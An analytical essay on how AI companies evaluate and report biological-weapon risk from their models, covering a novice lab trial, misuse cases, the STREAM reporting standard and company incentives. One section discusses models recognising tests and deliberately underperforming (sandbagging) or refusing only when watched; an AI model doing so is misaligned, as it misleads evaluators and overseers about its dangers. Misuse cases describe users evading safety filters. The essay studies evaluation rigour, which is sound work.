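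The early null results are also weak evidence about later models. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the published studies are too few and too narrow to predict the risk from models released in the following months and years. None of the small studies they reviewed tested models trained on biological data, or combinations of chatbots, biological tools and laboratory robots. Peppin and colleagues make some of the same criticisms, yet conclude that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their criticisms, because studies too weak to show a danger can't rule one out.

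Ho and Berg take a middle position. They do not think company evaluations provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But the tests cover a decent part of the process, and models do well on them, so Ho and Berg cannot rule out the danger and think Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3. They interpret the evidence much as the sceptics do, and disagree with them mainly about what a company should do before better evidence arrives.

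### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Better evidence requires testing people in a laboratory, and few researchers had done so before 2025. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing in July 2024 how GPT-4o could help people with standard experimental tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, which Active Site ran in the summer of 2025.

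The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance. They attempted five tasks with harmless materials that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

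Very few people in either group completed all three tasks:

With models: 4 ÷ 77 = 5.2%

Internet only: 5 ÷ 76 = 6.6%

The model group did slightly worse, but one more success there would have made the two rates almost equal.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group. A trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But only five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 people in the model group (16.9%) would have had to finish for the difference to be significant on the trial's one-sided test. That is about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, so the models could have helped considerably without the trial detecting it.

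The researchers' own calculation leads to the same conclusion. It uses odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, from 5/71 to 10/71, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to 12.3%, and the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If they had tripled the odds, raising the success rate to 17.4%, the chance would have been about 73%. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but not against a doubling.

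Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with a language model, but the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

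The models seemed to help people get started and make progress. The model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

These results only partly support the sceptics' argument about hands-on skill. Growing cells takes sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices managed it with just the internet. They had much more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those errors were gaps in the models' knowledge, and newer models may well do better. On the other hand, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, presumably because techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

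The trial was both easier and harder than a real attempt. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But the participants could not study at home, had only eight weeks and did not always use the models well; 40% of the model group, for example, never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

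The study was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies whose models were tested. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, and employees of several AI companies helped with the design and operations. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main outcome in advance and blinded the assessors, which left little room for anyone to influence the main result.

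### Newer models and better trials

The participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week. Models' scores on SecureBio's virology test have risen considerably since then, so the estimate of 1.42 may be too low for the models of late 2026. It may also be about right, if the novices' own inability to ask good questions and spot bad answers held them back.

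Anthropic's virology trial with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, found a 2.5-fold improvement, which suggests a larger effect. However, Anthropic reported an average score, whereas Hong and colleagues counted people who succeeded in the lab, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Plans written with Mythos Preview had about four critical failures on average, which can still earn a respectable score but would probably cause a real experiment to fail.

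The Planned Obsolescence essay proposes a trial that would come closer to settling the question. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, about three months and a space like a garage laboratory, and would have to find the protocol and buy the equipment. Trusted specialists could take over any steps too dangerous for the participants. This design would answer the objection about laboratory access, which Hong and colleagues' trial could not answer because Active Site provided the laboratory.

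Such a trial would cost far more than anything companies had announced when the essay appeared, and a company could hardly repeat it for every new model. People would also need to agree beforehand on how to interpret the result. The essay's author asks whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic measures, or whether it would have to be 50%. A company that waits for the result before deciding can always find a reason why the number is not high enough.

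### What reported misuse adds

Companies can also learn from what people do with models after release. Anthropic described five cases involving working scientists in its September 2026 report, which was the source of the news that it had blocked some scientists. It did not name the scientists in these cases or accuse them of intending harm.

In one case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In another, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application for virus research in about an hour. Two cases involved research on toxins, and the filters let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. In the remaining case, a platform gave scientists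 access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model.

Some of the scientists in these cases appeared to have laboratories, materials and years of training already, so the obstacles that sceptics cite to argue that an amateur attack is unlikely would not have stopped them. A trial with undergraduates cannot show how much a model would help people like these. The platform also exposes a gap in companies' testing, because each company evaluates its own model but an attacker can get help from several.

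These cases do not measure uplift. Anthropic had no comparison group, and a scientist who writes a grant application in an hour saves time but does not necessarily produce better science. The company could also report only the activity it had noticed. When it searched 30 days of use linked to state institutions that it regards as adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence that Claude is bringing biological attacks closer. However, the cases show that skilled people want this kind of help enough to evade the company's controls, which no benchmark could have shown.

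### Models that recognise a test

A test can also understate a model's abilities if the model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sandbagging could lead a developer to apply inadequate protections, but they did not measure how often it happens.

OpenAI noticed more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests, but recognising a test is not the same as underperforming on it. Most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. A company therefore has to find out whether the model can tell it is being tested, and then whether its answers change when it can.

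If models do behave differently in tests, it is mainly low scores that become less reliable. A model cannot fake an ability it lacks, so a high score would mean as much as before. But a low score could come from a weak model or from a capable one that was holding back, so the company could no longer rely on the only result that had been reassuring. This would affect the earlier example in the same way as weak elicitation, but would be harder to correct. When testers miss an ability because they used poor prompts, an attacker may well miss it too, whereas a model that holds back only in tests would give the attacker its full help.

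Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. If a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises that it is being tested, it might still answer them in ordinary use. Companies now rely partly on refusals in these tests to justify releasing their models.

Testers can make their questions look more like ordinary conversations, or check whether a model's scores fall when the purpose of the test is obvious. They can also fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, to make it harder for the model to score below its real ability. Barnett and Thiergart think fine-tuning could work for abilities that people can already demonstrate. It would be much less useful for novel weapons, because nobody has examples to train the model on.

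## Can outsiders check the published reports?

Outsiders can judge how well a company dealt with these problems only if its system card contains enough detail. A score of 60% means little unless readers also know what the questions were like, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how specialists did on the same test, and what score would have worried the company.

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues turned these needs into a checklist, the reporting standard STREAM. Most of them worked for METR, SecureBio, Stanford or the research institute GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts, some at AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities, not expert probing or trials with people.

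### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the company should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability the test concerns, the scores that would suggest the model has or lacks that ability, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what marked the answers |
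| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the active safeguards, and how testers drew out its full ability |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely improvements, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

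At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, a company that uses human graders does not have to describe an automated one.

A company gets half a point for a criterion ("partially satisfied") if it gives all the minimum information. To get the full point ("satisfied"), it must also give all or most of the further detail that STREAM lists. For a human baseline, the minimum is the number of participants and their qualifications, and the further detail is how the company recruited them. A company that reports testing 15 people with doctorates in microbiology, but not how it recruited them, would get half a point.

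McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion. This standard is very strict, because a missing sentence about recruitment counts as much as a missing margin of error. The information must also appear in the system card itself, even if the benchmark's creators have published it elsewhere, so readers could find some of the missing details themselves. A high score for reporting doesn't guarantee that the tests were good, because a company could describe a useless test perfectly.

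### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because few others were as detailed, so the rest of the industry's reports were probably worse. The companies had published the cards before STREAM existed and had never promised to follow it.

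For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini card, although all three discussed it.

OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it (55%), counting those it met only partly. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23 (48%) and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19 (26%). Quality also varied within a single card, and one of OpenAI's other tests met only 8 of 22.

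The companies did better as a group. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one had met it fully. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology scores, for example, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the same test. Each company could therefore have improved its card considerably by adopting the others' practices.

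None of the three met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. They gave no example questions and no full account of their elicitation. The most serious gap is that they did not say what evidence would have overturned their conclusions. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 70% on a hard virology test and concludes that the model is below the threshold. If the company had announced beforehand that 65% would be worrying, it would now have to explain that conclusion. Without such an announcement, readers cannot tell whether the test influenced the decision, because the company might have reached the same conclusion at 90%.

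McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how to do this well. Before testing begins, a company tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. Two of the conditions are that the model beats the experts' average on two benchmarks and that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

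Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and they do not want the conditions to be binding. They point out that OpenAI already set indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic had gone further and published thresholds for individual tests, but had not said how it would combine the results into a decision. Publishing a threshold also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Ho and Berg could question the fivefold uplift threshold in the Claude Opus 4 trial only because Anthropic had published it.

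### How a missing detail can mislead

OpenAI's o3 system card showed no improvement over o1, the model's predecessor, on the laboratory problems in SecureBio's virology test, but SecureBio found an improvement when it used a different format. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% in a format where the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested them in the format it recommends, where the model must select every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

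The easier format could hide this gain. Suppose that, in a set of 100 questions, both models can recognise one correct statement on the same 59. The older model can also judge all the other statements correctly on 35 of those, and the newer model on 44. If the models only have to pick one answer, partial knowledge earns full marks, so both score 59%. If they have to find every correct statement, they score 35% and 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version had reached its saturation point, which can happen well below 100% if the remaining questions are flawed or too hard for both models.

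The format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The nine-point gap is also uncertain. If each model answered all 322 questions once, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 7.5 points, so the improvement was probably real but could have been small. OpenAI could not have known SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 card, but it could have warned readers that its format was easier, as it did when it changed the format of a test on laboratory protocols.

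In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts took the harder format. Even so, a company would normally want a model to score below experts before using a test to rule out danger, and Gemini did not clearly score below them on any of the six.

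### Did the results support the conclusions?

By June 2025, critics were making a broader complaint, that the companies' published results did not support their claims about safety.

OpenAI said that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, but had not crossed the High threshold. It gave o3 four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as nearly saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on the other three. Those scores look more like a reason for concern than a reason to rule out that ability, and OpenAI did not explain why it placed the model just below the threshold instead of just above it.

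Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet help consistently or completely with the hardest stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended probing, which could well have supported that conclusion, but published only the six multiple-choice results. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if stronger.

Anthropic had already accepted that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous, so the critics concentrated on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time without the stronger protections. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests it had relied on to reach that conclusion. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model could still be dangerous. Anthropic had also warned that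 the LAB-Bench test was too saturated to rule out danger from an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it reported LAB-Bench results for the Claude 4 models without repeating the warning.

The critics also suspected that developers' tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities, although their clearest examples came from tests of the ability to do AI research rather than biology. On one set of tasks, a model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, but had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind raised one of its scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

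A difference that large is not surprising. If a model has a 15% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is:

1 − 0.85⁸ = 73%

Giving a model several attempts at a task is a fair test only if the user can recognise which one worked. A programmer can run eight versions of a program and keep the best, but a novice with eight laboratory protocols might have to try each one in the lab. Single-attempt scores may therefore understate the danger less in biology than in programming. Readers can judge this only if the company reports how many attempts it allowed.

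The critics showed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not made their case publicly. The companies' conclusions could still be right, since they may have had persuasive evidence that they did not publish. But by the end of 2025, both had changed position and said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities.

### Which details are too dangerous to publish?

Companies can reasonably defend some of these omissions on the grounds that the missing details could help an attacker. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish key information about its evaluations except for sensitive details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), likewise advises evaluators to withhold dangerous questions and answers, ways of getting round safeguards, and a large part of any test that later models might train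 on.

This explains why companies keep most of their questions private and say little about how they got past a model's refusals. It is a weaker excuse for publishing no examples. In 2024 OpenAI published partly redacted questions from its GPT-4 study, and ISED suggests that evaluators write artificial examples where real ones would be too dangerous. Anthropic could have done either for the 33 private questions about biological weapons that it put to Claude Opus 4. Without an example, readers cannot tell whether those questions tested factual recall or the ability to plan.

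Developers can safely publish some details of their elicitation, such as the number of attempts, the time limit and access to web search, but a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also regard some of their methods as commercially valuable, which would be a reason other than safety to withhold them.

Safety does not explain the other gaps. Publishing a margin of error, the number of questions in a test or the average score of a group of virologists would not help anyone build a weapon. A company could also state, without revealing any questions, that its conclusion would change if its model beat experts on two named tests. If it worries that a fixed threshold would encourage staff to aim just below it, it could make the threshold provisional instead of leaving it out. Deciding which omissions safety justifies is a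 matter of judgement, and neither ISED nor Reed and colleagues divide them in exactly this way.

Companies also leave out such details when there is no danger in publishing them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds, including mathematics and programming. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt or the limit on the length of the answer. On tests that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Developers therefore probably omit some details of their biological tests out of habit rather than for safety.

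When details really are hazardous, STREAM also allows a company to show them privately to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the system card. The company then gets the same credit as if it had published the details.

### What has changed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have improved their reporting in some respects since 2025, but it is still hard to tell what would change their conclusions. The assessment below informally compares the two companies' documents with STREAM's main criteria. It does not assign scores or cover Google DeepMind.

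OpenAI now publishes some of its indicative thresholds. This let readers see that, in one test, whether GPT-Rosalind-6 was above or below the High threshold depended on how refusals were treated. OpenAI has been less clear about its Critical threshold. It has not published a threshold for the simulated laboratory, so readers do not know what score on that test would overturn its judgement that GPT-6.2 Astra is below Critical.

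Anthropic now says more about its doubts. In June it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons, but said it was uncertain about that judgement. It also lists corrections at the front of its system cards. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had contributed to its virology test. STREAM asks for this kind of information so that readers know who wrote a test and its answers.

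Anthropic, however, has moved away from what STREAM asks for on thresholds. Under its February 2026 policy, the company puts less emphasis on scores that would rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to the online guide *RSP Evaluations*. An overall assessment may well be more accurate now that models score near the maximum on so many tests. But it is harder to check, because there may be no particular result that would have changed the conclusion.

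Anthropic also relies on comparisons between its own models. In May, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the abilities of the company's most capable model, and it later reached a similar conclusion about Opus 5 by comparing it with Mythos 5. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a "ratcheting" effect, which is the same problem as measuring uplift against last year's model. The comparisons also make the cards harder to check, because a reader assessing the danger of Opus 5 has to go back to the Mythos 5 card.

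The outside review of Mythos 5.1 shows what readers can do when a company does give details. In one task, the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. Anthropic disclosed that it had allowed the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), while human participants had two to three hours. MCNAIR priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Those prices alone would give a somewhat higher range:

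2 hours × $150 ÷ $50 = 6 times

3 hours × $250 ÷ $50 = 15 times

On either estimate, the model might have scored higher with a larger budget, and a well-funded attacker would have little reason to stop at $50.

MCNAIR still agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached CB-2. But the conclusion depended mainly on the opinions of specialists, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Readers cannot check these opinions the way they can redo a calculation about tokens, because they have never seen the answers the specialists judged. Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, so readers lacked the kind of independent statement that STREAM accepts in place of hazardous details.

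Comparing companies is also difficult, as it is with models. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reported that companies still used different methods, baselines and reporting formats for their biological evaluations. It recommended a standard format for reporting uplift, which STREAM does not yet provide. This assessment is not entirely independent, because two of the researchers who wrote STREAM worked at GovAI.

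### Can outsiders repeat the tests?

A reader who doubts a score could try to rerun the test, but few people do this even for harmless subjects. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had a score reported by only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported scores on the same measure, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

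Repeating a biological test is harder because many of the questions are private and the public version of a model has safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 have made it impossible to measure the model's abilities directly. Anthropic can also adjust its filters at any time, so outsiders who run the same test a month apart may get different scores even if the underlying model has not changed.

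Tests of the public version can still show what an ordinary customer could get from it. But Anthropic decides whether a model has reached CB-2 by judging what it could do without those filters, and an outsider with a normal account cannot test that.

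## What do companies gain or lose by the result?

Outsiders with ordinary accounts can't find out what a model would do without its filters, so they have to rely on the developer's judgement. The developer has money at stake in that judgement. If it decides that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has to pay for safeguards, turn away some customers and perhaps delay the release.

### What a company pays

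Companies disclose little about these costs, but Anthropic has given a few figures for its filters, which are separate models and so use extra computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that one version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The cost seems to have fallen since. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the filters made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

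An extra refusal rate of 0.38% is about one request in 260. Most customers would hardly notice that, but biologists notice far more because the refusals fall mainly on them. A drug company that pays for Claude Fable gets an older model for most of its biology and chemistry work unless Anthropic has vetted the company for fuller access. Amodei said in June that the sciences would need such vetting, and that Anthropic could "piggyback" on the rules drug companies already have for handling dangerous material, according to The Irish Times.

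Some scientists also object to the power this gives a company. One professor told the journal *Science* that firms like Anthropic can decide that a line of research is dangerous and "just shut it down". The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson quotes the remark in *Anthropic Park 2* but disagrees with it, because he thinks academics have policed risky virus research badly themselves.

The cost of crossing a threshold depends on the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that reaches CB-1 needs filters, vetted access, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic already has all of these, so the next CB-1 model adds little expense. For CB-2, the company promises to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and to share what it learns about likely threats with policymakers. It recommends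 that the whole industry adopt much stronger security, enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

OpenAI has committed itself to a much more drastic step at its upper threshold. If a model reaches Critical in biology, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This could stop the company's main project, whereas a High rating adds an expense. OpenAI therefore has a stronger reason to find that a model falls short of Critical than that it falls short of High, and its evidence on Critical is also harder for outsiders to check.

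Better testing costs money too. Jasper Götting, who leads AI research at SecureBio, told the Financial Times that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". The results would either reassure the company that paid for them or give it a reason to restrict its own product.

### What a release is worth

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has made its side of this trade unusually visible. It published its prospectus in October 2026 and was still revising it on 17 November, the date of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Customers mostly pay for what they use, and the five largest bring in about a quarter of the total. In the third quarter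 alone, revenue reached $16.96 billion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. That works out at:

$16.96 billion ÷ 92 days = about $184 million a day

A delayed model would cost Anthropic far less than that, because its older models would stay on sale. The damage would come from customers moving to a rival with a better model. According to the prospectus, the company's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That equals some 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, so it needs to keep growing to meet those commitments.

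Anthropic has even more at stake in investors' expectations than in revenue. Some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when its prospectus came out, down from roughly $2 trillion a week before, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. At the lower figure, news that reduced the company's value by 1% would wipe out $15 billion, nearly a full quarter's revenue. The filters cost little compared with these sums, but a long delay or a model that Anthropic cannot sell at all would be expensive.

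Rivalry makes a delay harder to accept. Amodei has called on AI developers to slow the release of new abilities, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that it would not list in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Postponing the listing may be a real sacrifice, but falling markets were leading other companies to do the same around that time.

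### Reasons to be cautious

A company that underestimated a dangerous model could lose far more than it saved. Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the Financial Times that "one screw-up" would destroy whatever trust the public still has in science and medicine. The AI company responsible would presumably suffer first. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

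This threat is weaker than it looks, though. An attack is unlikely in any given year, and investigators might never establish which model the attacker had used, or whether it had helped. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so if an attack did $5 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1.5 trillion could not pay for most of it. Even a perfectly selfish and well-informed company would therefore spend too little on prevention. By contrast, the sales lost to a delay appear in the company's next accounts.

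Employees can push for caution from inside a company. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them, to let staff report breaches anonymously, and not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI lets staff ask for a summary of test results and its safety group's advice. Employees who leave can also harm a company. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But employees generally own shares, so their wealth also depends on the company's releases.

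### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think companies are biased towards finding danger. A warning that a model could help make a weapon can also advertise how powerful the model is. It can also help a company get rules passed that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the California law his company had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

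A company gives up almost nothing by issuing general warnings, so they are poor evidence of what it believes. A formal decision that a model has reached a threshold is better evidence, because it leads the company to add filters and refuse some requests. Anthropic sent its best model's biology customers to an older model. If it only wanted to look powerful, it could have issued the warnings without doing this.

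This argument has become weaker for the lower thresholds. By the end of 2025 all the leading American developers had said that their strongest models might help novices, so a company no longer puts itself at much of a disadvantage to its main rivals by saying so. A developer that claimed its new model was still harmless might even seem to be behind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on how the company complies with AI laws, describes treating models as over a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when the company could not rule this out. That may well have been the right decision each time, but at the High threshold it also did the company little harm.

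Anthropic's prospectus gives a rare chance to compare what a company tells the public with what it tells investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* emphasises the warnings, including one that people could misuse AI "to design biological weapons". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Both readings can be right, because lawyers put every conceivable risk into a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits. Readers therefore learn little from the fact that a risk is mentioned, and more from how much it is emphasised. If Mowshowitz is right, the prospectus is evidence against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates danger to impress investors.

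### The June 2026 letter

On 4 June 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies signed a letter about biological weapons. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. They asked Congress for a law on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online from specialist suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, and the full text is in the foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

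The letter asks that suppliers of DNA and makers of the machines that produce it be required to check requests for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. Suppliers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace an order later. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar to make screening compulsory had been before Congress since February, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*.

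On a favourable reading, the executives used their influence to support a sensible measure that biosecurity experts have wanted for years. Suppliers that would have to obey the law also signed, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. So did sceptics of dramatic claims about AI, such as Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*. The letter is fairly restrained, describing the evidence on present danger as "genuinely mixed" and pointing out that the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, signed it although he considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to Enikos's Greek account of *New York Times* reporting.

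On a less favourable reading, AI companies asked the government to regulate another industry rather than their own. The letter proposes no duties for AI developers, such as compulsory tests, outside checks or limits on release. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls the danger one that the companies' "own technology has helped create", yet the DNA industry would bear the new costs. The letter also tells legislators that AI now outperforms virologists with doctorates on technical questions in their own fields, a claim that is alarming but also flatters the companies. Some coverage credited the companies with requesting more than they had. Semafor reported that they had called for laws "to prevent AI being used to create bioweapons", which sounds like a request for rules on AI.

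The suppliers' signatures fit either reading. A supplier that already pays for screening would gain from a law that forced cheaper competitors to pay for it too. This gives it a selfish reason to support such a law, even if the law is a good one.

Screening would also not remove the need to test models. Christine Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative and signed the letter, does not think screening should be the only guardrail. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards did fairly well at getting past the kind of screening software that suppliers use. The letter partly allows for this, since records would help investigators trace an order that slipped through and catch the attacker, though possibly too late to prevent the attack.

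The letter is therefore weak evidence about whether the companies are honest in their evaluations. The signatories gave up very little by signing it, and they could have had good reasons to sign whether or not they thought their own models were dangerous.

### Who makes the decision?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend what to do with a model but cannot block its release. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he chooses, appoints the group's members to one-year terms, which it can renew, and picks the chair. Leadership makes the final decision, can accept any remaining risk, and can act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

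OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, and its published rules for the group do not limit what members may own. Altman received no stake when the company restructured in October 2025, but his position and reputation depend on its success.

At Anthropic, staff draft each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The officer also has to approve relevant decisions on developing and releasing models, and so can block them, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. Anthropic has published no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after the decision. They have to approve it in advance only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from its rivals' models.

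The two people who decide may both be founders. Amodei is one, and in October 2024 Anthropic made another, Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the prospectus, a company controlled by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the share sale. The founders stand to become extremely rich from the sale, though Amodei has written that they have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder who keeps that pledge has less to gain personally from a release, but would still want the company to survive and lead.

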